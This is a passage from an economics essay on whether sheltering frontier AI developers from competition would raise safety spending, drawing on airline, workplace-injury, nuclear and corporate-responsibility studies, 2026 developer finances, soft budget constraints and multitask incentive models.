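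On their account, a company that is sure to be first would invest in safety as far as those outside pressures make it worthwhile. If it could also keep later competitors out, customer pressure would weaken but not disappear. The resulting level of safety would be far below the complete safety that a single team would choose in the race model.

Askell and colleagues' claim about motives is more doubtful. They argue that companies' motives other than profit, such as the wish to benefit people, will generally favour responsible development and rarely work against it, so they treat a company that cares only about profit as close to the worst case. But the wish for a quiet life is also a motive other than profit, and it can make a manager slow to abandon an unsafe project.

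### Proposals to slow down together

In 2026, people at the leading developers began to ask for relief from competition. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), senior employees of several labs signed a statement in July that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down and improve safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

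Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all subscribers to those services. They argued that the chief rivals in AI had illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

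Amodei had already acknowledged in his essay that antitrust law might stand in the way, and suggested that the US government mediate the talks between labs "or at least enable" them.

Antitrust law exists because many collective action problems among companies are good for everyone else. In a price war, each company would be better off if all of them stopped, but customers gain from the lower prices. Askell and colleagues argue that a race to the bottom on safety is different because it harms the public. They add that companies can agree to maintain a certain level of safety and still compete in research. A general slowdown would restrain the research too, and subscribers are paying partly for better models. An agreement on minimum testing would probably be easier to defend than a slowdown, but it would relieve less of the competitive pressure.

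Companies would also have to keep to the agreement. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when companies trust one another, when they all gain a lot by cooperating and lose a lot if everyone cheats, and when each has little to gain by cheating or to lose if a rival cheats. A developer that slows down could lose a great deal if a rival secretly carries on, so cooperation is hard unless companies can check what their rivals are doing.

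Even if every company respected a slowdown, they might not spend the savings on safety. Suppose a developer spends 10 billion dollars a year training new models, a slowdown cuts this to 6 billion, and its subscribers keep paying because no rival has anything better. The developer now has an extra 4 billion dollars a year, and if the agreement covers only pace, its managers can choose what to do with the money. The plaintiffs made a related complaint when they accused the companies of trying to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

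### Escaping trouble and growing rich

When competition eases, an AI developer can better afford safety because a delay no longer drives customers to a rival, but its managers must still choose to pay for it. Studies of other industries can test whether managers do, as long as we distinguish the claim that firms in financial trouble neglect safety from the claim that firms with more money than they need spend some of it on additional safety. The case for sheltering a developer that is already financially secure depends on the second claim.

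It is easy to confuse the effect of escaping financial trouble with the effect of extra profit. In an invented example, one airline makes a loss equal to 5 per cent of its revenue and has 6 accidents per million flights. A second breaks even and has 4. A third makes a profit of 10 per cent, a fourth makes 20 per cent, and each has 3. A researcher who fits a straight line to the four will report that profit improves safety. But all of the improvement comes from getting out of trouble, and the airline making 20 per cent is no safer than the one making 10 per cent.

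### Airlines

Airline accidents are hard to conceal, which makes the industry a good one for studying this question. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident records of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profit in the year it happens. The comparison also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected every airline in a given year.

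When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), it had 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is only 1.8 times its standard error, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline's good years with its own bad ones. The link is therefore unlikely to exist only because some airlines had managers who were good at both profit and safety.

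Smaller airlines seemed to account for most of the link between profit and accidents. At the largest airlines, the estimated effect was close to zero, though the accident data were too sparse to prove that size mattered. Rose found a clearer difference by size in the incidents (hazardous events that stop short of serious harm) reported by 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3 per cent fewer at medium-sized ones, but about 1 per cent more at large ones. But airlines differ in how readily they report incidents, so this comparison is less reliable than the one for accidents.

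Most of these airlines were not rich. Between 1981 and 1986, the small ones lost an average of 0.8 per cent of revenue before interest and tax, and the large ones earned only 2.3 per cent. Rose's results are therefore mainly about airlines moving into or out of financial trouble. Rose suggested that the largest airlines might have found it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors might have watched them more closely. If either is right, profit stops affecting safety once an airline has enough money or is supervised strictly enough.

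A later study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern among large American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015) reports that accidents were most common when airlines were close to their profit targets, and less common when they were well above or below them. Madsen suggested that managers may unconsciously give safety less attention when profits are near the target.

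Of the airlines in this research, those that far exceeded their targets are the most like firms with a rent, and they were safer than those near their targets. But airlines that fell far short were safer too, so money cannot be the whole explanation. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, some earlier studies had found that safety improved with profit, and others that it declined. The studies might well have produced these conflicting results if each fitted a straight line to a different part of a curve.

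### Cash, debt and injuries at work

Profit can rise for reasons that also affect safety, such as a better manager or a newer fleet. To avoid this problem, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, looked for events that changed how much cash firms had but had little to do with safety. They used injury data from about 25,000 American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. Firms prevent injuries by replacing worn machines, training staff, and keeping faulty equipment off until it's fixed. This spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and managers can't point to the accidents it prevented.

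Cohn and Wardlaw first found that when a firm's debt rose by 22 per cent of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate the following year was 5.6 per cent above the average. Firms that borrow heavily may differ in other ways, so they then studied three sudden changes in cash. The table gives the estimated effect of a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6 per cent of a firm's assets (again one standard deviation).

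| What changed | Firms most affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | Down 8.7% | Not significant in comparisons within the same industry |
| The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 | Those with a lot of debt due within a year | Up 11.9% | The two groups of firms already differed |
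| Oil prices from 2002 to 2009 | Oil producers, at their workplaces outside oil extraction | Down 8.4% when prices rose | Only 19 firms |

The tax holiday and the credit crisis changed firms' cash by less than a third of this amount, so the measured effects were only 2 to 3 per cent. Still, the three events affected different firms, and any explanation other than cash would have to account for all three results. The oil result contrasts with Jensen's account of the 1980s, in which oil companies wasted their spare cash on exploration and acquisitions. Some of the later windfall seems to have made workers safer, though the same companies may also have wasted part of it.

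Firms with little debt are the best guide to what a secure company would do. After the tax holiday, the estimated change in injuries, as a percentage of the average rate, was roughly

2.4 − 25.5 × (debt ÷ assets)

When oil prices rose, a firm with debts equal to half its assets had about 10 per cent fewer injuries, according to the first of two statistical methods. A firm without debt had about 2 per cent more, but that increase is only marginally significant. The benefit disappears when debt falls below about 10 per cent of assets under this method, or below about 27 per cent under the second. The extra money seems to have improved safety mainly at firms that had been short of it.

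Other research on debt and safety mostly agrees. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study by Dionne and others, which found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries rose after firms broke the terms of their loans and lenders pressed them to cut costs. This is a drawback of Jensen's remedy for slack, since debt that stops managers from wasting money can also stop them from spending it on safety. But Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the 2003 study used a small sample, and that firms can cut safety in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule.

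There is therefore fairly good evidence that financial trouble harms safety, at least for ordinary accidents that happen often enough to study statistically, but much less evidence that rents improve it. More profit made no clear difference at the largest airlines, and windfalls did not reduce injuries at firms with little debt. The most profitable airlines in Madsen's study were safer, but possibly for reasons unrelated to money. None of these studies followed a firm as it gained a large, lasting rent, so they don't rule out a safety benefit.

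Managers may also have an unusually strong reason to spend on workplace safety, because injuries hurt the firm as well as its workers. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each injury cost a firm about $99,000 through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other expenses. If much of the harm from an AI accident fell on outsiders, as Askell and colleagues expect, a developer would have less reason to prevent it, however much cash it had.

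Managers can neglect safety measures even when they would be profitable. Zhang (2025) found that injuries were more common when shareholders were distracted, especially at firms with weak governance. This is only an association, but it fits the idea that managers put off safety work when nobody is watching. It also suggests that the effect of pressure on managers depends on who applies it. A lender worried about repayment may want cash immediately, while a long-term shareholder bears the cost of later accidents.

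### Nuclear plants that began to face market prices

Many American nuclear plants offer a test from the opposite direction, because they came under more competitive pressure. Until the late 1990s, utilities ran the country's reactors, and regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the 103 reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices (Davis and Wolfram, 2011, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). Some policymakers feared that the new owners would sacrifice safety for profit.

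Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at reactors that were sold with changes at those that utilities kept, to account for industry-wide trends. The sold reactors became safer and produced more electricity. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reported fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less worker exposure to radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

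Hausman's explanation is that accidents became more expensive for the owners. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more than its running cost on every megawatt-hour, an owner who sells at market prices loses $14.4 million when an accident shuts it down for 30 days. A utility that can recover its costs from customers may lose much less, so it has less reason to maintain the plant well. Alchian and Kessel expected the same lack of concern at any firm whose owners could not keep extra profit.

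Reactors were much cheaper to run than the coal and gas plants they competed with, and Hausman notes that their owners had historically earned very large operating profits in these markets. The owners therefore had plenty of money and a strong reason to avoid shutdowns, so this is not a simple case of competition squeezing the money out of an industry. The sales also brought in new managers, and Davis and Wolfram report that three companies came to control more than a third of American nuclear capacity. Experience running many reactors might have improved safety without any change in incentives.

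The improvement is also uncertain. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) re-examined emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures of reactor safety, after correcting problems in the data and methods of earlier work. The estimated effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. The corrected results give little evidence that market prices made reactors much safer, and none that they made reactors more dangerous.

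Hausman warns against reading too much into the result even if it holds. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and minor events are only a rough guide to it. The incentive to be safe depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that incentive may fail if the plant is about to close anyway. An AI developer faces a similar incentive only if it would lose a lot of revenue over an unsafe model, for example because a regulator could order the model off the market.

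### Spending on good causes

Safety can also resemble the charitable and environmental work that companies do beyond what the law requires. Researchers often measure this work with social responsibility ratings, and profitable companies tend to score better. This could be because the work raises profits or because profits pay for the work.

Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman found support for the second explanation in *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*. During the internet bubble around 2000, companies that had struggled to raise money could get it more easily. Their social performance temporarily improved relative to that of companies that had not been short of money. The social ratings of companies that struggled to raise money also responded more strongly than those of other companies to a rise in share price or a fall in the cost of capital.

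As in the evidence on injuries, the companies that changed most were the ones that had been short of money. We can't infer from this how much more a company that could always afford good works would spend on them if it became richer. The motive is also unclear, because a company might spend on good works to please customers or because its managers enjoy it.

Cheng, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, tested whether managers give company money to favoured causes partly because they enjoy it. They used a 2003 cut in American dividend taxes, which let managers who owned shares keep more of any payout. If a manager owns 5 per cent of a company and the tax on dividends falls from 40 to 15 per cent, the manager keeps 4.25 cents of each dollar paid out instead of 3 cents, so giving that dollar to a favoured cause costs the manager more.

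Managers with hardly any shares should not respond to the tax cut, since it gives them almost nothing. Those with very large stakes should also respond less, because they were already paying for much of what they gave away. Cheng, Hong and their co-authors found that social performance fell more at companies whose managers owned a moderate stake than at companies whose managers owned very little or a great deal.

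They also studied shareholder votes on proposals to strengthen oversight of managers. A company where a proposal wins 50.5 per cent of the vote is probably much like one where it wins 49.5 per cent, except that the proposal passes. Social performance grew more slowly at companies where these proposals narrowly passed than at those where they narrowly failed. Together, the two tests suggest that some corporate good works are managerial amenities, as Machlup suspected.

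These results point the opposite way from Zhang's, which linked weaker oversight to more injuries. Here, stronger oversight slowed the growth of good works. Both findings would make sense if managers dislike the work of preventing injuries but enjoy supporting good causes. The studies use different companies and measures, though, and a social responsibility rating can combine useful work with publicity. Shareholders may also cut programmes that help the public but earn the company nothing.

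## Do AI developers have profits to spend, or only investors' money?

The research on airlines, hospitals and oil companies is mostly about organisations that covered their own costs. Some frontier AI developers don't yet. OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it receives from customers, and investors make up the difference. Managers can waste investors' money as easily as profit, but investors can stop providing it. How careful managers are therefore depends partly on whether they believe investors would ever stop.

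### Soft budgets

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state-owned firms in socialist economies almost never closed, however much money they lost. He called this a soft budget constraint. The economist Gérard Roland, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), explains that these firms wanted more and more supplies and hardly reacted to prices, so shortages spread through the whole economy. A factory manager has little reason to order less steel when its price rises if the state will cover the bill.

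Most early explanations were political, such as that governments rescued firms to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender who cares only about profit can also end up rescuing firms. In the paper's model, managers know from the start whether their project is good, but the lender finds out only after making the first loan.

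Suppose a good project costs 10 and returns 15 within a year. A slow project also costs 10, but it returns nothing in the first year and needs another 10 to return 12. No lender would knowingly pay 20 to get back 12. After a year, though, the first 10 can't be recovered. A lender who stops then loses 10, while one who lends another 10 and gets back 12 loses only 8 in total, so it is better to refinance. A manager who would gain from finishing a slow project can foresee this, and so asks for the first loan.

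The lender would like to threaten to stop, but managers won't believe the threat because carrying it out would cost the lender 2. The lender earns 5 on each good project and loses 8 on each slow one, so lending pays only if at least about 62 per cent of applicants have good projects. If fewer do, nobody gets a loan, including the managers with good projects.

A lender without enough cash for the second loan can solve the problem, because the manager then has to find another lender, who may refuse. Dewatripont and Maskin explain that the return on a slow project depends on how well the first lender supervises it. The second lender cannot observe that supervision, so cannot be sure that paying 10 will bring back 12.

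Suppose a finished slow project sells for either 25 or nothing. The chance of a sale is 60 per cent if the first lender supervises closely, which costs it 3, and 30 per cent if it doesn't. A sole lender supervises, because the better chance adds 7.5 on average, and so expects 15 minus 3, or 12. A second lender who contributes 10 needs about 16.7 from a successful sale to break even, which leaves the first lender 8.3. Supervision now adds only 2.5 to the first lender's expected income and still costs 3, so the first lender stops supervising. The second lender can foresee this. With a 30 per cent chance of a sale, even the full 25 is worth only 7.5 on average, so the second lender refuses to lend, and managers have no reason to start slow projects.

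Maskin (1996) adds in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* that a lender with enough cash may still refuse a second loan because it would tie up too much of its money in one project. But lenders who cannot keep funding a bad slow project cannot keep funding a good one either, so able managers turn to quick projects that earn less. Dewatripont and Maskin found that an economy can settle into either quick projects or long ones, and that everyone may be better off with large lenders and long projects, even though the lenders lose money on some bad projects.

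An AI developer has a soft budget if investors keep funding a project they would have refused to start had they known how it would turn out. Years of losses don't prove this. It is harder to judge in an investment boom, when a new investor may expect to resell a stake at a higher price before anyone knows whether the project works. That investor has less reason to worry about supervision than the second lender in the example.

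### What the developers earn

The table covers the three months to the end of September 2026.

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Main source of money for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion, before share-based pay | Customers and investors, about equally |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion | Customers for nearly all current costs, investors for expansion |
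| SpaceX, all businesses | $14.6 billion | Profit of $2.8 billion | Customers, including rival AI developers, and investors |

In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, Dina (2026) reports that OpenAI had an adjusted loss of $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter. Revenue then grew by $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so the loss widened to about $10.9 billion. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, but each additional dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of additional cost.

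OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay, which rose to 2.6 billion dollars in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. With that pay included, the loss was about 13.5 billion dollars. This loss differs from the cash OpenAI used up, because companies pay some costs in shares and others in a different quarter.

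Anthropic came close to breaking even. It lost 567 million dollars after an operating profit of 974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on 5 billion dollars of short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and on a 2-billion-dollar charge for matching employees' gifts to charity. If the short-term contracts cost even 13 per cent more than long-term ones would have, that extra expense would be enough to explain the loss.

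Anthropic's net loss in the same accounts is much larger, at 104 billion dollars for the first nine months of 2026, but it is a poor measure of waste. Most of the loss came from notes that investors could convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

The revenue figures in the table aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This makes OpenAI look somewhat smaller next to Anthropic but doesn't affect the size of either company's loss.

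SpaceX is harder to classify. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that its AI business, which includes xAI, had revenue of 7.56 billion dollars, up from 2.56 billion a quarter earlier. Part of this came from leasing computers to Anthropic and Google, two of xAI's rivals. The AI business also spent 16.4 billion on buildings and equipment, more than twice its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). In the same article, the analyst Craig Moffett argued that spending on this scale needs customers outside the technology industry. If an AI developer pays SpaceX with money raised from investors, SpaceX's revenue also depends on those investors.

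Unlike OpenAI, Google and Meta already earn large profits from search and advertising, which is how Meta could afford its losses on Reality Labs. Some of this money is probably rent in the strict sense, since a US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google's and Meta's managers can pay for AI without persuading new investors that it will succeed, so Jensen's worry about spare cash applies more directly to them than to OpenAI.

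### A loss can hide a rent

A developer that reports a loss may still earn a good return on each model. Suppose a company spends 4 billion dollars training a model, and the next year the model earns 7 billion, net of running costs. That year the company also spends 12 billion training a successor. It has made 3 billion on the first model but reports a loss of 5 billion for the year.

The managers can't spend the 3 billion on something else, though. If they stopped training new models, customers would leave for better ones and the 7 billion would disappear. But if rivals fell far behind or agreed to slow down, the company could halve its training budget to 6 billion and keep its customers. It would then make a profit of 1 billion instead of a loss of 5 billion.

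So a developer's present losses are a poor guide to what it would earn if sheltered from competition, and a better guide to how much it now spends on keeping up. Easing competition could free much of that money quickly, unless the company has already promised it to someone else.

### Where the money goes

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. About 48 cents of each dollar of revenue went to computing, 43 cents went to everything else, and 8 cents remained as operating profit.

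OpenAI paid even more of its income to a single supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that draws on reported audited accounts, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at 34 billion dollars and its revenue at 13.07 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, also a major investor in OpenAI.

Part of these payments covers the suppliers' costs for data centres, electricity and chips. But a supplier of something scarce can also earn rent by charging more than its costs, and the premium for short-term contracts suggests that some do. Some of the money also goes to chip makers. Anthropic has agreed to lease up to 120.5 billion dollars of computing from SpaceX through 2029, and the computers run on chips that SpaceX bought from Nvidia. Nvidia's operating profit has been more than half of its revenue in recent financial years, a far larger share than Anthropic kept even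 in its best quarter.

Customers also get some of the gains. Price reductions and discounts took about 600 million dollars off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also cutting prices aggressively. A developer that did not fear losing customers would have little reason to cut prices.

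Much of the gain from AI now seems to go to chip makers, cloud companies and customers rather than to the developers. Early investors have also made large paper gains, but these reflect what buyers of the shares expect developers to earn later.

Anthropic has promised a large part of its future income to suppliers. By the end of September, its commitments for computing and infrastructure totaled about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. At the third-quarter rate, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, so these payments could take roughly all of it, although revenue will probably keep growing.

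Such contracts limit managers in much the way that Jensen hoped debt would. They also mean that a developer saves little cash by postponing a model to test it, because it still has to pay for the computers. It could use them in the meantime for safety research or to serve customers with older models.

### Is researchers' pay a sign of slack?

OpenAI's share-based pay in the third quarter was 2.6 billion dollars, about 11 per cent of its total costs. Anthropic's can be estimated at roughly 1 billion dollars by taking the gap between its reported loss and its adjusted profit, then subtracting the charge for matching employees' donations. Neither figure includes salaries or shows how much went to researchers.

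Suppose a researcher could earn $1 million a year outside AI, adds $20 million to a developer's profit, and has an offer of $12 million from a rival. The developer has to pay at least $12 million to keep her. That is the market price of her work, but $11 million of it is also rent, because she would stay in AI research for not much more than $1 million. If a manager pays her $15 million to avoid an unpleasant negotiation, the extra $3 million is slack. If every rival disappeared, the developer could offer her much less and keep most of the $11 million.

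Total pay alone doesn't show how much of it is slack. A better test would be whether a developer pays people more than rivals would offer them, or keeps paying them after they stop doing useful work. Developers now compete hard for scarce researchers, so most of the high pay is probably the market price. By contrast, when managers were shielded from takeovers, their office staff's pay rose without any obvious change in what other employers offered.

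But the market price could be too high for the industry as a whole. If every bidder can easily raise money from investors, bids can rise above what customers' payments would support. Each company then has to match the others' bids, even though its managers aren't lax. Easy funding pushes up the price of computers in the same way.

Researchers might keep this income even if competition eased. They own shares, they know how the models work, and they can leave to start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. In the Minnesota mines, workers and local towns may have shared the rent for decades. A sheltered AI developer might likewise have to share its rent with staff before its managers could spend any on safety.

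### The case for slack

Capital is unusually cheap for the leading developers. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars and had already completed the first 11 billion. At that valuation, it could cover a year of losses at the third quarter's rate by selling about 3.5 per cent of the company. Existing owners may not object much to giving up so small a stake, particularly if the value of their shares keeps rising.

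Investors have also been forgiving. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure for annualised revenue in October was 20 billion dollars lower than the one it had given investors a month before. OpenAI was still able to keep raising money. Investors may be making a reasonable bet on its growth, but this also suggests that managers can miss expectations without losing their funding.

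Anthropic has even less need to raise more money from investors soon. Its stock-market listing on 19 November raised a record 81.3 billion dollars, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the 75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Nearly all the proceeds should go to the company, because about 97 per cent of the shares on sale were to be new ones, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing. Anthropic already had 146.6 billion dollars in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Together these sums would cover the coming year's payments to suppliers three times over. The new shareholders also cannot outvote the founders.

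Suppliers might also rescue a developer that ran short of money. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. A supplier that has invested heavily in a customer is in the same position as the lender whose first 10 is gone. It may have a stronger reason to continue, because if the developer spends the second 10 on the supplier's computers, which cost 6 to run, the supplier gains by refinancing if it gets back more than 6.

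This holds only if the computers would otherwise stand idle. When computing is scarce, the supplier could rent them to someone else for 10, so helping the struggling developer costs the supplier the full 10. A supplier is therefore most likely to rescue a developer after a slump in demand, which is also when developers would most need it.

Governments may have their own reasons to subsidise a developer. Maskin describes a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopoly deliberately stays inefficient to obtain a subsidy. Suppose the monopoly would earn 10 if it cut its costs and lose 20 if it did not. Society would still gain 80 from its staying open, and the monopoly can bargain for half of that, 40, as a subsidy. By refusing to cut costs, it ends up with 20 instead of 10. A government that depended on one developer for defence or cybersecurity could be in this position.

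In Segal's model, competition removes the temptation to gamble on a rescue. If many firms could do the work and the government needs only a few, it has no reason to subsidise the inefficient ones as long as enough others have cut their costs. A firm that stays inefficient in the hope of a subsidy will probably not get one. With several capable AI developers, any one of them could fail without leaving the government short of AI.

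### The case for discipline

The shortage of computing forces developers to make choices, because computers used to train one model cannot also train another or serve more customers. Many people see this as a reason for developers to be careful. But in Kornai's account shortages are also a symptom of soft budgets, since firms that expect someone else to pay will order as much as they can get. Anthropic's willingness to pay far more for short-term computing fits this description.

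Buying computing capacity at a high price also has a more ordinary explanation. Customers paid Anthropic about two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, so extra capacity could be worth buying even at that price. This reasoning is harder to apply to OpenAI, whose costs grew by more dollars than its revenue did. But outsiders don't know how much of the increase in costs went on future models, so they can't tell whether it reflects a soft budget or a large investment.

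The need to raise money is better evidence of discipline. The first $11 billion of OpenAI's new round roughly equals its adjusted loss in a single quarter, so its managers have to keep going back to investors. They have also made decisions that a manager seeking a quiet life would avoid. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT, although Altman had once called this a last resort and many users were furious.

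Rivals also put pressure on AI developers. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, then cut prices, released new models and grew faster than Anthropic in the third quarter. Managers who can lose the lead this quickly have little opportunity for a quiet life. They may still waste money by building too many data centres or buying too many firms in the race to stay ahead, but that would be closer to the spending that worried Jensen than to a quiet life.

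Fear of closure, which drives effort in Schmidt's model, is the weakest of these pressures. A company worth more than a trillion dollars is unlikely to close after a bad year, and so is the AI division of a profitable company. Managers at either have more reason to fear losing customers, employees or their own jobs.

On balance, managers at OpenAI and Anthropic are probably under enough pressure today to work hard, but it is less clear that they are under enough pressure to spend well. That pressure would weaken if one developer pulled far ahead. The leader would no longer have to match its rivals' releases, its growing profits would free it from raising money, and a government would find it harder to let it fail. Long-term contracts with suppliers might then be the main outside claim on its cash, and those would eventually expire.

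## Is AI safety work a duty that managers avoid or a cause they like to fund?

If one developer pulled far ahead, its managers would probably do more of the safety work they saw as a favoured cause and less of the safety work they saw as a duty. A duty here is a task that serves the firm or the public but requires effort from managers or brings them conflict or delay.

Suppose a security test costs a developer 10 million dollars and prevents losses of 12 million on average, but the chief executive dislikes the delay and arguments it causes as much as losing 5 million. A research institute also costs 10 million and brings in only 4 million, but the chief executive enjoys its prestige as much as gaining 8 million. A company under strong pressure to make a profit runs the test and doesn't fund the institute. A chief executive with slack skips the test, because avoiding the delay and arguments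 is worth more to them than the test's net gain of 2 million. They fund the institute because they value its prestige more than the 6 million it loses.

The developer spends 10 million on safety either way, so a steady safety budget can hide a decline in testing. The institute might still do more good than the test if its discoveries made later models safer.

### Which tasks are pleasant?

Publishable research is the safety work that managers are most likely to enjoy. It brings a company scientific prestige, attracts recruits and gives executives something to announce. Newhouse expected hospital administrators to overspend on prestigious equipment for similar reasons.

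Routine safety work is less appealing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists much of it, including keeping models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), testing how they behave, monitoring them and responding to incidents. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Someone may therefore have to stop a colleague's expensive experiment over what could turn out to be a false alarm. Leibenstein thought people under light pressure would give up some performance to avoid this kind of conflict.

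Refusing or postponing a release is harder to classify. It costs money and upsets colleagues who worked on the model, but a company without close rivals may find it easier to keep selling the old model than to launch a new one. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that managers shielded from takeovers opened fewer plants, and a lax AI developer might release fewer models. That would protect the public from some risks by accident, but it would not make the company more careful with models it uses internally.

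| Task | What managers may enjoy | What they may want to avoid | Likely effect of slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable research and prestigious teams | Reputation, recruits, a sense of purpose | Taking computers away from product teams | More |
| Testing, security, monitoring and incident follow-up | Little | Tedium, false alarms, stopping colleagues' work | Less |
| Refusing or postponing a release | Less risk of a scandal | Lost sales, and quarrels with staff and investors | Could go either way |

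These are guesses about typical managers. Some managers take great pride in good security, and a company they run might do more security work if it faced less competition.

### Why visible work crowds out the rest

Managers may neglect routine safety even if they don't dislike it, because other people can't easily see whether they have done it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the standard model of this problem. They used it to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Their answer was that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one draws time and attention away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may stop teaching anything that isn't on the test.

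Imagine a safety team that writes papers and also checks logs for signs that a model has misbehaved. On a flat salary, it does some of each. The company can count papers but can't tell how carefully the team reads the logs. In a simple version of the model, where the company can measure the work on papers exactly, the best bonus for an extra hour of that work is

v − k × h

where v is the value of an hour spent on papers, h is the value of an hour spent on logs, and k is the number of hours that leave the logs for each hour added to the papers.

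Suppose an hour on papers is worth 100 dollars and an hour on logs is worth 150. If each extra hour on papers takes 0.4 hours from the logs, the best bonus is 40 dollars. If it takes 0.8 hours, each extra hour adds 100 dollars of value but loses 120 dollars' worth of work on the logs. The formula then gives −20 dollars, so the company should pay no bonus and might even discourage extra papers. When luck affects the measure, the best bonus is closer to zero, because people dislike risk in their pay.

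Press coverage and conference invitations can draw a team towards papers just as financial rewards can. The problem also affects whole companies, since investors see revenue and new models every few months but never see the accidents that testing prevented. Strong pressure to raise revenue can therefore lead a company to neglect testing even when its managers have nothing against it.

This gives an argument for sheltering companies from competition even if their managers don't regard safety as a favourite cause. A company under less pressure for revenue is a little like a worker on a flat salary, who has no reason to abandon tasks that aren't measured. The nursing-home manager in the earlier example kept the night staff for much the same reason. But a flat salary protects log-checking only if the team will do some of it without a reward. If managers dislike routine safety work enough to avoid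 it, reducing the pressure on them won't help.

Another remedy is to make the visible task depend on the hidden one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). A manager who wanted a new model would then have to get the safety work done first. However, outsiders can check that a document exists more easily than they can judge the testing behind it, so a reluctant manager might supply good documents based on poor tests.

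### The superalignment pledge

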